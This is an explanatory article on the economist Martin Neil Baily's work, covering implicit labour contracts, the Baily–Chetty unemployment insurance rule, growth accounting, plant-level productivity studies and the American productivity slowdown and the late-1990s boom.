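# Martin Neil Baily: an economist of productivity, from the computer age to AI

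## Baily's career and his early work on unemployment

Martin Neil Baily (born 13 January 1945) is a British-born American economist. Since 1979 he has studied productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from the work and equipment it uses. From August 1999 to January 2001 he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House body that advises the US president on economic policy. Since 2023 he has written, mostly with co-authors, about generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content from patterns in its training data.

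Much of the economic argument about AI is about whether it will raise output per hour of work, by how much and for how long. Baily faced the same question about computers twice, first in the 1980s, when American firms were buying them in large numbers but productivity growth stayed low, and again in the late 1990s, when productivity growth picked up. He published his answers at the time, so readers can compare them with what happened next.

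### Career

Baily took a BA in economics, with a minor in natural sciences, at King's College, Cambridge, in 1966. He then earned a master's degree at Simon Fraser University in Canada in 1968 and a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1972. These dates and most of those below come from *Martin Neil Baily Résumé* (Baily, 2026), which also gives his birth year as 1945. Some online biographies wrongly give 1949.

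Baily lectured in Nairobi in 1972, then taught at MIT for a year and at Yale from 1973 to 1979. He studied unemployment during this period, and his co-authors on job-creation policy included James Tobin and Robert Solow, two of the leading macroeconomists of the time. In 1979 he joined the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington, as a senior fellow, where he turned to productivity and stayed for ten years. Brookings credits him with co-founding the microeconomics edition of its journal, the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity*, which he co-edited until 1999.

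He was a professor at the University of Maryland from 1989 to 1996. From 1991 to 1993 he was also vice-chairman of a National Research Council panel on how information technology was affecting service industries. He was one of the three members of the CEA from October 1994 to August 1996, then became a principal at the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, where he worked on the productivity studies of its research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. He returned to the CEA as chairman in August 1999, with a seat in President Clinton's cabinet, and left when the administration ended in January 2001.

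Baily worked at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another Washington think tank, from March 2001 to August 2007. He returned to Brookings that September and has been a senior fellow emeritus there since December 2020. He has also advised McKinsey since 2002. He lists corporate supporters, foundations and the National Science Foundation as funders of his research.

### Wages, layoffs and implicit contracts

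Baily's first influential work concerned the old puzzle of why wages do not fall far enough in a recession for everyone who wants work at the going wage to find it, as they would if labour were sold like wheat. Azariadis and Stiglitz (1983) note in *Implicit Contracts and Fixed Price Equilibria* that employment in the United States collapsed between 1929 and 1933 while real wages rose slowly. Union agreements also commonly fix money wages two or three years ahead.

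In "Wages and Employment Under Uncertain Demand", published in January 1974, Baily treated a job as partly an insurance policy. Costas Azariadis and Donald Gordon developed similar ideas at about the same time, and Rosen (1985), in *Implicit Contracts*, traces the theory to all three. The argument is that a firm's owners can spread their wealth over many investments, while workers can't do the same with their main asset, the ability to work. An outside insurer would struggle to cover that asset because the worker and employer decide between them who works and for how much, so the employer is the natural seller of insurance against a fall in pay.

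Suppose an hour of someone's work brings in $30 in good times and $20 in bad, and the two are equally likely. The firm could vary the wage to match, or it could pay a steady $25. The steady wage costs the firm the same on average and is much better for a worker who dislikes risk. It works like insurance, with the worker giving up $5 in good times as a premium and receiving an extra $5 in bad times as a payout. The arrangement is called an "implicit contract" because nobody writes it down.

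The theory does not explain layoffs on its own, although many economists hoped it would. They reasoned that a firm that had promised not to cut pay when demand was weak would have to cut jobs. In an ordinary model, a rigid wage causes unemployment because firms stop hiring where a worker's output no longer covers the wage. Under the contract above, as Azariadis and Stiglitz point out, the wage no longer determines how many people the firm employs. When the firm pays $25 for an hour worth $20, the extra $5 is an insurance payout, which is no reason to send the worker home. Workers who dislike risk would also rather all work shorter hours than have a few lose their jobs.

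Baily's own proposed explanation for layoffs was unemployment insurance. In the model in *On the Theory of Layoffs and Unemployment* (Baily, 1977), workers know when they take a job that the firm may lay them off. As the price of its product falls, the firm first shortens the working week and lays workers off only once hours have reached a minimum. The point at which layoffs begin depends on the income that workers expect if they lose their jobs, a large part of which is unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce workers' losses from a layoff, so both sides more readily accept a bargain that includes layoffs. In effect, the firm shifts part of the cost of insuring its workers onto the public. A tax that charged each firm for the benefits its own layoffs caused would remove this incentive, but Baily judged that the United States had no effective tax of this kind and predicted that its system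 encouraged layoffs.

The same article acknowledged a weakness in its treatment of wages. A firm that pays a flexible wage has no incentive to break the agreed rules on layoffs, but real firms do not seem to set pay that way in the short run. They seem to pay a fixed wage, which gives them a reason to break those rules. Workers, too, are tempted to collect the insurance in bad years and quit for better pay in good ones. Later theorists worked extensively on what might make both sides keep such unwritten bargains, such as reputation, or low starting pay that a worker recovers by staying.

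By the mid-1980s Rosen had concluded that contract theory did not explain the unemployment that Keynesian economists had in mind, the kind caused by wages and prices that fail to adjust. If the insurance were complete, laid-off workers would be no worse off than those who kept their jobs, which is not how people usually describe losing a job. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why pay varies less than the value of the work. Baily now describes it similarly, as an analysis of why wage inflation responds so slowly when there are more workers than jobs. He had already applied it to the stubborn inflation of the 1970s in *Contract Theory and the Moderation of Inflation by Recession and by Controls* (1976).

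### How generous unemployment benefits should be

Unemployment benefits can be too high if they encourage layoffs and let people take longer to find work. They can also be too low, since people who lose their jobs have to cut their spending. In "Some Aspects of Optimal Unemployment Insurance" (December 1978), Baily derived a rule for calculating the best level from only three numbers.

Raj Chetty (2006), in *A general formula for the optimal level of social insurance*, gives a simple derivation. A government taxes people in work to pay a benefit to people out of work. Let it raise the benefit by enough for an unemployed person to spend one more dollar. The gain is the value of that dollar to someone who is short of money, written u′(c_u), where c_u is consumption while unemployed and u′ is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more spending. The cost falls on people in work,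 who consume more (c_e) and miss a dollar less. They must pay more than a dollar, however, because higher benefits lengthen unemployment. If a 1 per cent rise in benefits lengthens it by ε per cent, the bill for each extra dollar is 1 + ε. At the best benefit level the gain equals the cost:

u′(c_u) = (1 + ε) × u′(c_e)

Put differently, the proportional gap between the two marginal utilities should equal ε. For a modest fall in consumption that gap is roughly the size of the fall, Δc/c, multiplied by relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how many per cent marginal utility rises when consumption drops by 1 per cent. This gives Baily's rule:

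γ × Δc/c ≈ ε

In a country where people who lose their jobs cut consumption by 10 per cent and risk aversion is 2, the left-hand side is 0.2. If the elasticity ε is 0.5, the insurance value of another dollar of benefit is well below its cost, and benefits are too high. Lowering them would increase the fall in consumption, and the two sides would be equal when it reached 25 per cent.

The approximation matters here. Baily's version assumes that marginal utility rises in a straight line as consumption falls, whereas in most models it rises faster and faster. Chetty found that the shortcut could put the best benefit more than 30 per cent too low, and added a term to correct it:

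γ × Δc/c × (1 + ½ρ × Δc/c) ≈ ε

Here ρ, the coefficient of relative prudence, measures that curvature. In the standard utility function with γ = 2, ρ is 3. The left-hand side in the example rises only from 0.2 to 0.23, so benefits are still too high, but the two sides are now equal when consumption falls by about 19 per cent instead of 25. Solving the original equation exactly gives 18 per cent.

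Critics had complained that Baily's model was too simple because it left out borrowing limits, private insurance and spouses who might take a job. Chetty showed that a formula of the same form still holds when these are included. People have already arranged their savings and job search as well as they can, so a small change in either makes almost no difference to their welfare. Such behaviour therefore affects the formula only through the measured fall in consumption and the measured elasticity. The one visible change is that ε must be divided by the share of their lives that people spend in work, which is usually close to 1.

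Chetty's proof holds wages fixed and ignores how firms respond, so it does not cover the extra layoffs that Baily predicted in 1977. A later paper, *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, extends the rule in that general direction. It keeps what economists now call the Baily–Chetty rate and adds a correction for how benefits affect the tightness of the labour market.

The benefit level that the rule recommends depends heavily on its inputs. Gruber (1994), in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance*, used American data from 1968 to 1987 and found that food spending fell by an average of 7 per cent when people lost their jobs. Gruber estimated that without benefits the fall would have been over three times as large, or more than 21 per cent. That is still less than the 25 per cent that the simple rule requires in the example, so on those inputs the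 best benefit is zero. Gruber's own calculations supported benefits at the levels then in force only if people were strongly averse to risk.

Cohen and Ganong (2025), in *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance*, reopened the question by re-estimating the elasticity. They collected 57 studies and found that statistically significant positive results were at least eight times as likely to be published as other results, which made benefits look more harmful to job-finding than they are. Their corrected elasticity for the average American worker is 0.34, which implies an optimal benefit of 28 per cent of former pay. Without the correction, they too would have found an optimal benefit of zero. Even 28 per cent is below the median rate in every US state, so the rule as they apply it still favours less generous benefits than Americans now receive.

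### Later work and the measurement of productivity

Baily has also written a good deal on subjects other than unemployment and productivity. At the Peterson Institute he wrote *Transforming the European Economy* (2004) with Jacob Kirkegaard, followed in 2009 by a study of what the US could learn from other countries about pension reform. After the financial crisis of 2008 he worked on bank regulation. He co-wrote *The Squam Lake Report* (2010) with a group of other economists, co-chaired reform groups at the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Bipartisan Policy Center, and studied the effects of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law. From 2018 he led a project on retirement with Ben Harris, which produced *The Retirement Challenge* (2022).

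Baily has studied productivity consistently since 1979. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people have more to work with, because they are more skilled, or because firms find better ways to use what they already have. Growth accounting is the method for separating these causes. Robert Solow, Baily's co-author from the 1970s, set out its basic form in 1957.

The method splits growth in labour productivity into contributions from capital per hour and workforce skills, plus a remainder. A rise in capital per hour is called capital deepening. Economists weight the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of national income and the growth of skills by labour's share, assuming that capital and labour each earn roughly what they add to output. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined.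 TFP growth is the usual measure of technological progress.

Suppose output per hour grows by 3 per cent in a year. Capital per hour grows by 5 per cent, and capital receives 30 per cent of national income, so capital deepening contributes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. Workforce skills improve by 1 per cent, and labour receives the other 70 per cent of income, so better skills contribute 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. That leaves 3 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 points for TFP.

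An office that buys computers can therefore raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP, if the gain is no larger than expected from the extra equipment. Because TFP is whatever is left over, it also includes the errors in measuring everything else. If statisticians missed half a percentage point of output growth, for example by overlooking an improvement in quality, they would report labour productivity growth of 2.5 per cent and TFP growth of only 0.3 per cent.

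## Why productivity slowed and computers did not help at first, 1979 to 1998

When Baily turned to productivity in 1979, American growth had been weak for six years. From 1948 to 1973, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.45 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 29 years. From 1973 to 1987 it grew by only 0.84 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take 83 years to double. Baily and Gordon (1988) set out to explain these figures in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*. About nine-tenths of the fall in growth came from slower TFP growth, and hourly pay after inflation almost stopped rising.

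The official price of a given amount of computing power fell by 14 per cent a year between 1969 and 1987. Firms' investment in computers, adjusted for their growing power, rose by 24 per cent a year from 1979 to 1987. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth did recover in manufacturing, which includes the firms that make computers, but stayed close to zero in the rest of the economy.

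| Growth in output per hour, per cent a year | 1948–73 | 1973–79 | 1979–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses outside farming | 2.45 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| Manufacturing | 2.82 | 1.38 | 3.39 |
| Outside manufacturing | 2.32 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

### Obsolete capital

Baily's first explanation concerned older equipment. *Productivity and the Services of Capital and Labor* (Baily 1981) began from the finding that most of the slowdown was in TFP, so changes in the recorded quantities of capital and labour explained little of it. But growth accounting assumes that the services firms get from their capital rise and fall with the recorded stock. A factory designed for cheap oil may stay in the records at full value after oil has become so expensive that its owner seldom runs it. Statisticians would then overstate the capital in use and record the lost output as a fall in TFP.

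If a tenth of the capital stock became useless over five years without anyone recording it, capital in use would grow about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the statistics showed. With capital receiving 30 per cent of national income, output growth would be 0.6 points a year lower (0.3 × 2), more than a third of the slowdown. In the 1970s, stock market investors valued companies well below the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment, which Baily saw as support for the idea.

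The hypothesis might also have resolved a contradiction. Bosworth (1982) reasoned that if a shortage of capital was holding productivity back, the pre-tax return on capital should have risen and the ratio of capital to output should have fallen. Instead, the return fell and the ratio rose. Overstating the capital stock would produce this pattern by making the return look too low and the ratio too high, so Bosworth tested whether faster obsolescence had inflated the official estimates. Baily (1982) returned to the question industry by industry, comparing his hypothesis with other possible causes, including slower technical change and firms' responses to expensive energy.

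The most direct test came from the market for used machines. If expensive energy had made older equipment obsolete, its resale price should have fallen. In *Energy, Obsolescence, and the Productivity Slowdown*, Hulten, Robertson and Wykoff compared prices before and after the energy shocks for four types of used machine tool and five types of used construction equipment, and found no general fall. Prices of used construction equipment, which uses more energy than machine tools, tended to rise after 1973. This is strong evidence against the energy version of Baily's hypothesis, but it covers only equipment that is regularly resold. It would miss a large loss in the value of a chemical plant that never came up for sale.

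In *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research* (Baily, 2023), Baily called the abruptness of the slowdown a continuing puzzle, even though the journal's editors had suggested the oil shock and the recession and inflation that followed as causes. He thought useful innovations had probably become harder to find, but that should have slowed growth gradually.

### Output that the statistics missed

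Some of the missing growth may have happened without being counted. Baily and Gordon concluded that mismeasurement explained "some, but not much" of the slowdown, no more than about a third, or 0.5 of the 1.6 percentage points.

Their estimate is fairly low because an error can explain a slowdown only if it got worse. Suppose statisticians had missed half a point of growth every year since 1948. True growth would have been 2.95 per cent before 1973 and 1.34 per cent afterwards, and the drop would still be 1.61 points. The error must also affect goods and services that final buyers purchase. Undercounting rail freight makes the railways look less productive and their business customers look more productive, but it doesn't change the total. Undercounting the air travel that households buy does lower the total. Baily and Gordon found an example in the consumer price index for air travel, which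 ignored the new discount fares and so greatly exaggerated the rise in ticket prices.

Computers made such errors more likely. In 1986 government statisticians began to use a price index that tracked the cost of a calculation instead of the cost of a machine. A manufacturer that doubled a computer's power without raising its price now counted as having doubled its output. Statisticians had no similar way to measure the output of the banks and shops that bought the computers. Cash machines let bank customers withdraw money at midnight, but banks didn't charge separately for that convenience, so statisticians had no price to record. The national accounts of the time also estimated much of banks' real output from the hours their staff worked, a method that left almost no room for measured productivity to grow.

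Longer opening hours can lower measured productivity, since a supermarket that stays open late pays staff to serve few customers. Baily and Gordon found signs that supermarkets had knowingly accepted this to offer more convenience and variety. Consumer services made up 35 per cent of national output, so small measurement errors there could add up.

They did not assume that all the computers were producing something valuable. A firm may profit from a computer that helps it take customers from a rival, while the economy as a whole gains nothing. Firms may also use new machines badly for a while. Some of the disappointment may have come from expecting too much of computers when they were still a small part of the capital stock. If computers earned 1 per cent of national income and their stock grew by 24 per cent a year, their contribution to annual growth under growth accounting would be only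 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 percentage points.

The upper limit of a third is open to challenge. Baily and Gordon described it as resting on hard evidence and some speculation, and the value of convenience is especially hard to measure when nobody pays for it separately. Some official figures were also suspect. They showed output per hour in construction falling by almost 40 per cent between 1967 and 1987, which Baily and Gordon found hard to believe, particularly when compared with the Canadian figures. But even if they had missed as much measurement error as they found, more than a third of the slowdown would have remained.

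### Differences between plants

Baily, Hulten and Campbell (1992), in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants*, used Census Bureau records of individual plants in 23 industries to separate productivity gains within factories from gains made when better factories grew at the expense of the rest. Statistics for a whole industry combine the two.

They defined an industry's productivity as the average for its plants, weighted by each plant's share of output. Let p be the logarithm of a plant's TFP, so that a rise of 0.01 is about 1 per cent, and let s be its share of output. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. The change in the industry's productivity is then the sum of three parts:

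- gains within surviving plants: Σ s₀ × (p₁ − p₀)
- shifts of output between surviving plants: Σ (s₁ − s₀) × p₁
- entry and exit: Σ s₁ × p₁ for new plants, minus Σ s₀ × p₀ for plants that left

In a simple example, two plants each make half of an industry's output. Plant A starts with p = 1.00 and plant B with p = 0.80, so the industry average is 0.90. Five years later, A is at 1.02 and makes 60 per cent of the output, while B is still at 0.80 and makes 40 per cent. The average is now 0.6 × 1.02 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.932, a rise of 0.032. Gains within plants contributed 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010. The shift of output towards A contributed 0.1 × 1.02 − 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.022, more than twice as much.

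The real results were less lopsided. The table leaves out computer manufacturing, as the authors preferred, because TFP there rose by around 80 per cent or more in each five-year period and outweighed everything else.

| Change in TFP over the period, per cent | 1972–77 | 1977–82 | 1982–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains within surviving plants | 2.80 | −6.08 | 7.16 |
| Shifts of output between them | 1.92 | 2.49 | 2.82 |
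| Entry and exit | −0.09 | 0.41 | −1.00 |
| Total | 4.62 | −3.18 | 8.98 |

Whether an industry did well or badly depended largely on what happened inside its plants. Shifts of output towards better plants added a steady 2 to 3 per cent to productivity in each period, including the one that ended in the deep recession of 1982. The authors therefore warned against policies to prevent plants from closing. Closures were common even in thriving industries. They found that these patterns did not change dramatically between periods of slow and fast growth, so a breakdown in competition between plants does not seem to have caused the slowdown.

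The differences between plants also persisted. Weighted by employment, 61 per cent of the plants in the top fifth of their industry in 1972 were still there in 1977, and 42 per cent were there in 1982. New plants typically started well below average, and the survivors needed about ten years to catch up. Old plants were only slightly less productive than newer ones, which gives little support to the idea that ageing capital seriously reduced productivity, although many old plants had installed new equipment.

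Baily, Hulten and Campbell attributed the persistence mainly to good management, though they acknowledged having no direct measure of it. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Timothy Bresnahan suggested demand as another explanation. A car plant's output per worker depends heavily on whether its model sells, so a company that designed a small car just before petrol prices rose would look well managed. Another commentator, Richard Caves, cited Canadian evidence that the entry and exit of plants matter much more in some industries than the American average suggested.

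The formula has a flaw, which Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001) corrected in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*. If every plant in an industry has p = 1.00 throughout, the industry's productivity does not change. But if plants with 10 per cent of output close and new ones end up with 20 per cent, the formula gives a gain of 0.10 from entry and exit and a loss of 0.10 from shifts between survivors. Foster and colleagues fixed this by measuring each plant against the industry's starting average, so that a new plant adds to growth only if it is more productive than that average. They also separated out the contribution of plants whose share and productivity changed together. In the earlier example, the 0.022 from shifts becomes 0.020, plus 0.002 because plant A both grew and improved.

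Errors in the records are harder to remove. If a plant overstates its final output, it appears both larger and more productive, which inflates the contribution from shifts. The results also depend on the industries and period chosen. Foster and colleagues report that gains within plants made up 87 per cent of TFP growth from 1982 to 1987 in the 23 industries with computers included, but a later study of all manufacturing put the figure at 58 per cent. Entry and exit also contribute more over ten years than over five, since more plants have time to open, close and improve.

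In *Downsizing and Productivity Growth*, Baily, Bartelsman and Haltiwanger used similar records to study American manufacturing plants in the 1980s. Plants that raised productivity while adding workers contributed almost as much to overall productivity growth as plants that raised it while cutting jobs. Many people believed that manufacturers had become more productive by cutting jobs, which was plausible because total manufacturing employment had fallen as productivity rose. Those national totals hid the large group of plants that became more productive as they grew. The finding does not show that downsizing failed where firms tried it.

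### Comparing industries across countries

Plant records show how much factories differ but give little evidence of why. In the early 1990s the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) began a series of studies that drew on people who knew how the firms worked. Solow chaired the academic advisers and brought in Baily. The teams compared output per hour in the same industry across several countries. They adjusted for quality where they could, for example by counting better cars as more output, and then looked for the causes of the gaps.

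Baily recalls that several obvious causes of productivity gaps between countries mattered less than expected. Factories in rich countries had much the same equipment, because its makers sold it worldwide. Workers' schooling was seldom decisive either. Brazilians commonly blamed a lack of schooling for the low productivity of their housebuilders, about a fifth of the American level, but most workers on the American sites had little schooling too. American builders put up many copies of the same house on one site and brought in plumbers and electricians only when they needed them.

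The car industry was the clearest example of organisation making companies more productive. Toyota designed cars that were easy to assemble, acted on its workers' suggestions and helped its suppliers cut costs. These methods were not secret, and General Motors ran a factory in California jointly with Toyota from the 1980s, but for many years it did not apply them in its other American plants. Its managers believed their own methods were best, and the union feared its members would lose protections.

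Such cases suggested that firms adopt better methods when competitors force them to. Baily and the economist Hans Gersbach tested this in 1995 on manufacturing industries. They gave the most productive country in each industry a score of 100 and scored the others relative to it. They built an index of each industry's exposure to the leader from three equally weighted parts: competition from the leader's firms at home, competition with them in other countries, and sales in the leader's own market. Industries with more exposure tended to be closer to the leader's productivity, a correlation Baily calls strong, though not perfect.

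The link between the index and productivity is limited evidence of cause, because an industry has to be fairly productive already to sell cars in Japan or compete with Japanese firms elsewhere. Two of the three parts of the index may therefore be partly results of high productivity. This objection applies less to competition at home, and the case studies give some evidence that such competition raises productivity. Swedish banks, for example, became more efficient after Sweden let foreign banks in.

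Owning computers likewise gave no country a lasting lead, because any country could buy them. In the 1990s some German shops still trained cashiers to memorise their products so they could serve customers without checking labels. Scanners made that skill unnecessary and could also track stock, but the most productive retailers went further and built their warehousing and deliveries around such systems.

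Baily and Solow reviewed the studies in 2001, and Baily has since acknowledged their limits. Other researchers cannot repeat them except at great expense, because much of the evidence came from consultants' knowledge of particular firms. MGI published its reports, but McKinsey, which sells advice on management, paid for the research that found management to be very important. Later academic work on management reached similar conclusions, although some of it was also done with McKinsey. The finding on schooling is harder to reconcile with the large body of research showing that education raises earnings. Baily suggests that both can be true because skilled managers and engineers can design work so that other employees need little education.

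Some findings also depended on what counts as output. MGI judged German brewing inefficient because local rules protected many small breweries, and Germans objected that drinkers preferred local beer. Baily proposed lifting the rules to see what people bought. If they still paid more for local beer, its higher value would count as output and the small breweries would be productive.

Even where the diagnosis was right, it explained why one country's industry lagged another's at a given time, but not why growth had slowed in almost all rich economies from around the 1970s, including in the industries that led the world.

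## The boom of the late 1990s and the slow growth that followed

American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s after more than twenty years of weakness. When Baily became chairman of the CEA in August 1999, output per hour had been growing at nearly 3 per cent a year since 1995, about twice its average rate since 1973. The CEA had to judge how long the faster growth would last, because the government's budget forecasts depended on it.

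### How the CEA explained the acceleration

Until late 1999 the available figures were consistent with an ordinary upswing. That October the Commerce Department revised the national accounts, partly with data from a new economic census, and productivity turned out to have grown faster than economists had believed. The CEA applied growth accounting to the new figures in the Economic Report of the President (2000). It did so again in *The Making of the New Economy* (2001), the first chapter of the next year's report.

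| Change in annual growth since 1973–95, percentage points | 1995–99 (2000 report) | 1995–2000 (2001 report) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Workforce skills | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| TFP in making computers | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Business cycle | not separated | 0.04 |
| Total (parts may not add up, because of rounding) | 1.47 | 1.63 |

Information technology accounted for all of the extra capital deepening. In the 2001 version it added 0.62 points, while slower growth in other kinds of capital subtracted 0.23.

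The CEA could not measure the productivity of computer makers directly, so it used prices. If computers of a given power become cheaper relative to everything else, their makers are probably becoming more efficient. Relative computer prices fell by 18 per cent a year before 1995 and by 29 per cent a year afterwards. Computers made up about 1.25 per cent of business sales, so the efficiency gains of their makers added roughly 0.0125 × 29 = 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The CEA's own figure was 0.39, up from 0.16 before 1995.

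The largest item, TFP in the rest of the economy, is the least certain because it is calculated as a remainder. For example, statisticians can measure national output by adding up either production or incomes. The two totals should be equal, but from 1995 to 1999 the income measure grew half a percentage point a year faster. The CEA used the average. If it had used the production measure alone, its estimate of growth after 1995 would have been about a quarter of a point lower, and most of that reduction would have come out of the 0.70.

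The CEA therefore looked for the gains in individual industries. It divided the economy into halves by how much each industry spent on information technology. Output per worker accelerated in both halves after 1995, but the acceleration was more than 50 per cent greater in the half that spent more. Productivity improved a great deal in wholesaling and retailing, which employed a quarter of private-sector workers. Productivity growth slowed in banking, which also used computers heavily. The CEA said the pattern was consistent with its explanation but did not prove it, because the industry data covered only a few years and measured some services badly.

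Faster productivity growth also helped explain why inflation stayed low when unemployment fell to about 4 per cent. If pay rises by 4 per cent a year and productivity by 1.4 per cent, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.6 per cent. If productivity unexpectedly grows by 2.9 per cent, that cost rises by only about 1.1 per cent, and firms have less reason to raise prices. The CEA estimated that an unexpected rise of one percentage point in productivity growth temporarily lowered the unemployment rate consistent with stable inflation by 1¼ points. The effect would fade as workers came to expect faster growth and asked for larger pay rises.

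### Gordon's narrower explanation

Robert Gordon, who had worked with Baily on the 1988 study of computers and the slowdown, praised this analysis of inflation in *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000) but took a much narrower view of the productivity revival. He found that annual productivity growth had risen by 1.35 percentage points between 1972–95 and 1995–99, and attributed 0.54 points of this to the business cycle. When demand grows unusually fast, firms get more out of their existing staff before they hire, which raises productivity for a while.

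Gordon regarded the other 0.81 points as a real change in trend, but traced it to durable goods manufacturing, which includes computers and telecommunications equipment. He found that trend TFP growth had slowed in the other 88 per cent of the private economy. Those industries owned most of the computers, so Solow's remark about computers and productivity still seemed to apply to them.

Gordon thought the reason was that computing power had become very cheap while people's time remained fixed. He suspected that early uses of computers had already brought the largest gains, and that additional speed and memory were worth less and less. Much of what people did on the internet replaced something they already did, such as ordering from a catalogue, and many firms built websites only to protect their market share. The economic historian Paul David had made the opposite prediction in 1990. Electric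 motors raised factory productivity substantially only in the 1920s, decades after their introduction, and David expected the benefits of computers to arrive late as well.

The CEA and Gordon disagreed most directly about the business cycle. The CEA estimated that strong demand had already pushed productivity about 2 per cent above its trend by 1995 and that the gap had barely widened since, so its table attributes only 0.04 points of the acceleration to the cycle. It added that even if the cycle had contributed half a point a year, more than a full point of the acceleration would remain. This argument defended the size of the non-cyclical acceleration well, but its breakdown by source less well. An extra half-point for the cycle would cut TFP growth outside computer making from 1.00 to about 0.5, and Gordon would have credited part of the remainder to other manufacturers of durable goods.

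The CEA had been less sure a year earlier. In its 2000 report, it acknowledged that the business cycle might account for some of the unexplained half of the acceleration, and that productivity in 1999 was probably above its trend.

### After the stock market fell

Technology shares had been falling since the spring of 2000. In January 2001, just before Baily left office, the CEA forecast slower growth but saw "no sign of an end to the expansion". It failed to predict the recession that began that March, but its productivity forecast has to be judged separately.

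In "Do We Have a New E-conomy?" (2001), Baily and Robert Lawrence, who had served with him on the CEA, argued that the gains had spread beyond computer making. They pointed to faster productivity growth in service industries that bought a lot of information technology. Baily wrote "The New Economy: Post Mortem or Second Wind?" (2002) alone, after the recession and after statisticians had revised output growth downwards. He still concluded that the underlying rate of productivity growth had risen, and expected it to stay above its 1973–95 average.

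Data from the next few years supported him. Gordon (2004), in *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*, reported that productivity had grown considerably faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 1995 to 2000. If the boom had been responsible for much of the earlier improvement, productivity growth should have weakened when the boom ended. Gordon (2003) had called the performance since 1995 extraordinary in *Exploding Productivity Growth*, a paper that Baily discussed at Brookings. Investment in information technology contributed less to growth after 2000, but faster TFP growth more than made up for it. However, productivity often rises quickly after a recession, so three years of data were not enough to determine how much of the gain was permanent.

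*Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses later official figures for TFP by industry, which give a clearer answer.

| TFP growth, per cent a year | 1987–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business outside farming | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| All manufacturing | 0.83 | 2.05 | −0.02 |
| Computers and electronic products | 7.41 | 10.27 | 2.24 |
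| Wholesale and retail trade | 1.56 | 2.55 | 0.17 |
| Services | −0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Information | −0.09 | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Construction | −0.29 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| Finance, insurance and property | −0.43 | −0.22 | 0.18 |

TFP growth rose in trade, information and services after 1995, so the gains were not limited to durable goods. The business cycle does not explain them either. Baily and his co-authors note that TFP accelerated by much the same amount in estimates adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. On both points the evidence favours the CEA over Gordon's 2000 paper, although it includes four more years of growth than Gordon had data for.

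Gordon was right, however, that electronics manufacturing was very important. In 2001 the CEA credited computer manufacturing with only about 11 per cent of the acceleration. But the 2025 paper covers a broader industry that includes chips and communications equipment, and it identifies faster improvement in information technology as the primary cause of the surge. Manufacturing as a whole accounted for about half of TFP growth between 1987 and 2004.

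Competition helped speed up that improvement. In the 1990s the chipmaker AMD began to sell processors as good as Intel's, and Intel responded by releasing faster generations of chips sooner. It is unclear whether Intel was inventing faster or releasing designs it already had. Cheaper and better computers encouraged firms to write more software, which gave customers a reason to buy more computers. Large retailers such as Wal-Mart used the technology to expand across the country, taking business from less productive shops.

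Baily and colleagues are much less certain about the role of government. In 2001 the CEA attributed the boom to technology, changes in how firms were organised, and the Clinton administration's policies, including deficit reduction and opening markets to trade. In their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues find it hard to say whether policy had a major influence. They think it probably helped that American firms could easily buy land and change the size of their workforce, since stricter zoning or labour rules might have slowed the spread of large retailers.

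### Trade and lost jobs

The United States lost many jobs after 2000 even though productivity was growing fast. Firms that can make more with each hour of work need fewer workers unless their sales also grow, and sales were weak. Many Americans blamed imports and the movement of office work to India. Baily and Lawrence examined these explanations in "What Happened to the Great US Job Machine?" (2004).

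Baily and Lawrence estimated how many American jobs went into producing exports and how many it would have taken to make the imported goods at home. Manufacturers had cut nearly 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2003. They attributed about 314,000 of these cuts, or 11 per cent, to trade, and traced them to weak exports rather than rising imports. Most of the rest came from weak demand at home combined with rising productivity. They also found that the number of service jobs moving to India was small compared with total American employment in services.

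This kind of calculation can miss some effects of trade. If a factory automates because a foreign rival is undercutting it, the calculation attributes the lost jobs to productivity. The study also ended only two years after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001. Baily now gives trade more weight. The 2025 paper treats Chinese exports as a major cause of the decline in manufacturing employment, with the fall in domestic demand growth "just as important". It also cites research linking a sharp fall in factory jobs to the permanent trade status that the United States gave China around the time it joined the WTO.

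### The return of slow growth

The surge ended in about 2004. In the 2025 paper's figures for the whole business sector, output per hour grew by 1.55 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and by 3.26 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004. TFP growth accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in the growth rate, close to the CEA's 2001 estimate. After 2004, TFP growth and capital deepening both returned to roughly their earlier pattern.

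Manufacturing was the main reason for the slowdown. Much of the production of computers, phones and other devices moved abroad after China joined the WTO. Many American companies still designed these products at home, but official statistics count design outside manufacturing and miss some of its value. Retailers and wholesalers had also made most of their large productivity gains by then. Productivity in finance and other services improved, but not enough to compensate. Measurement errors do not appear to explain the slowdown.

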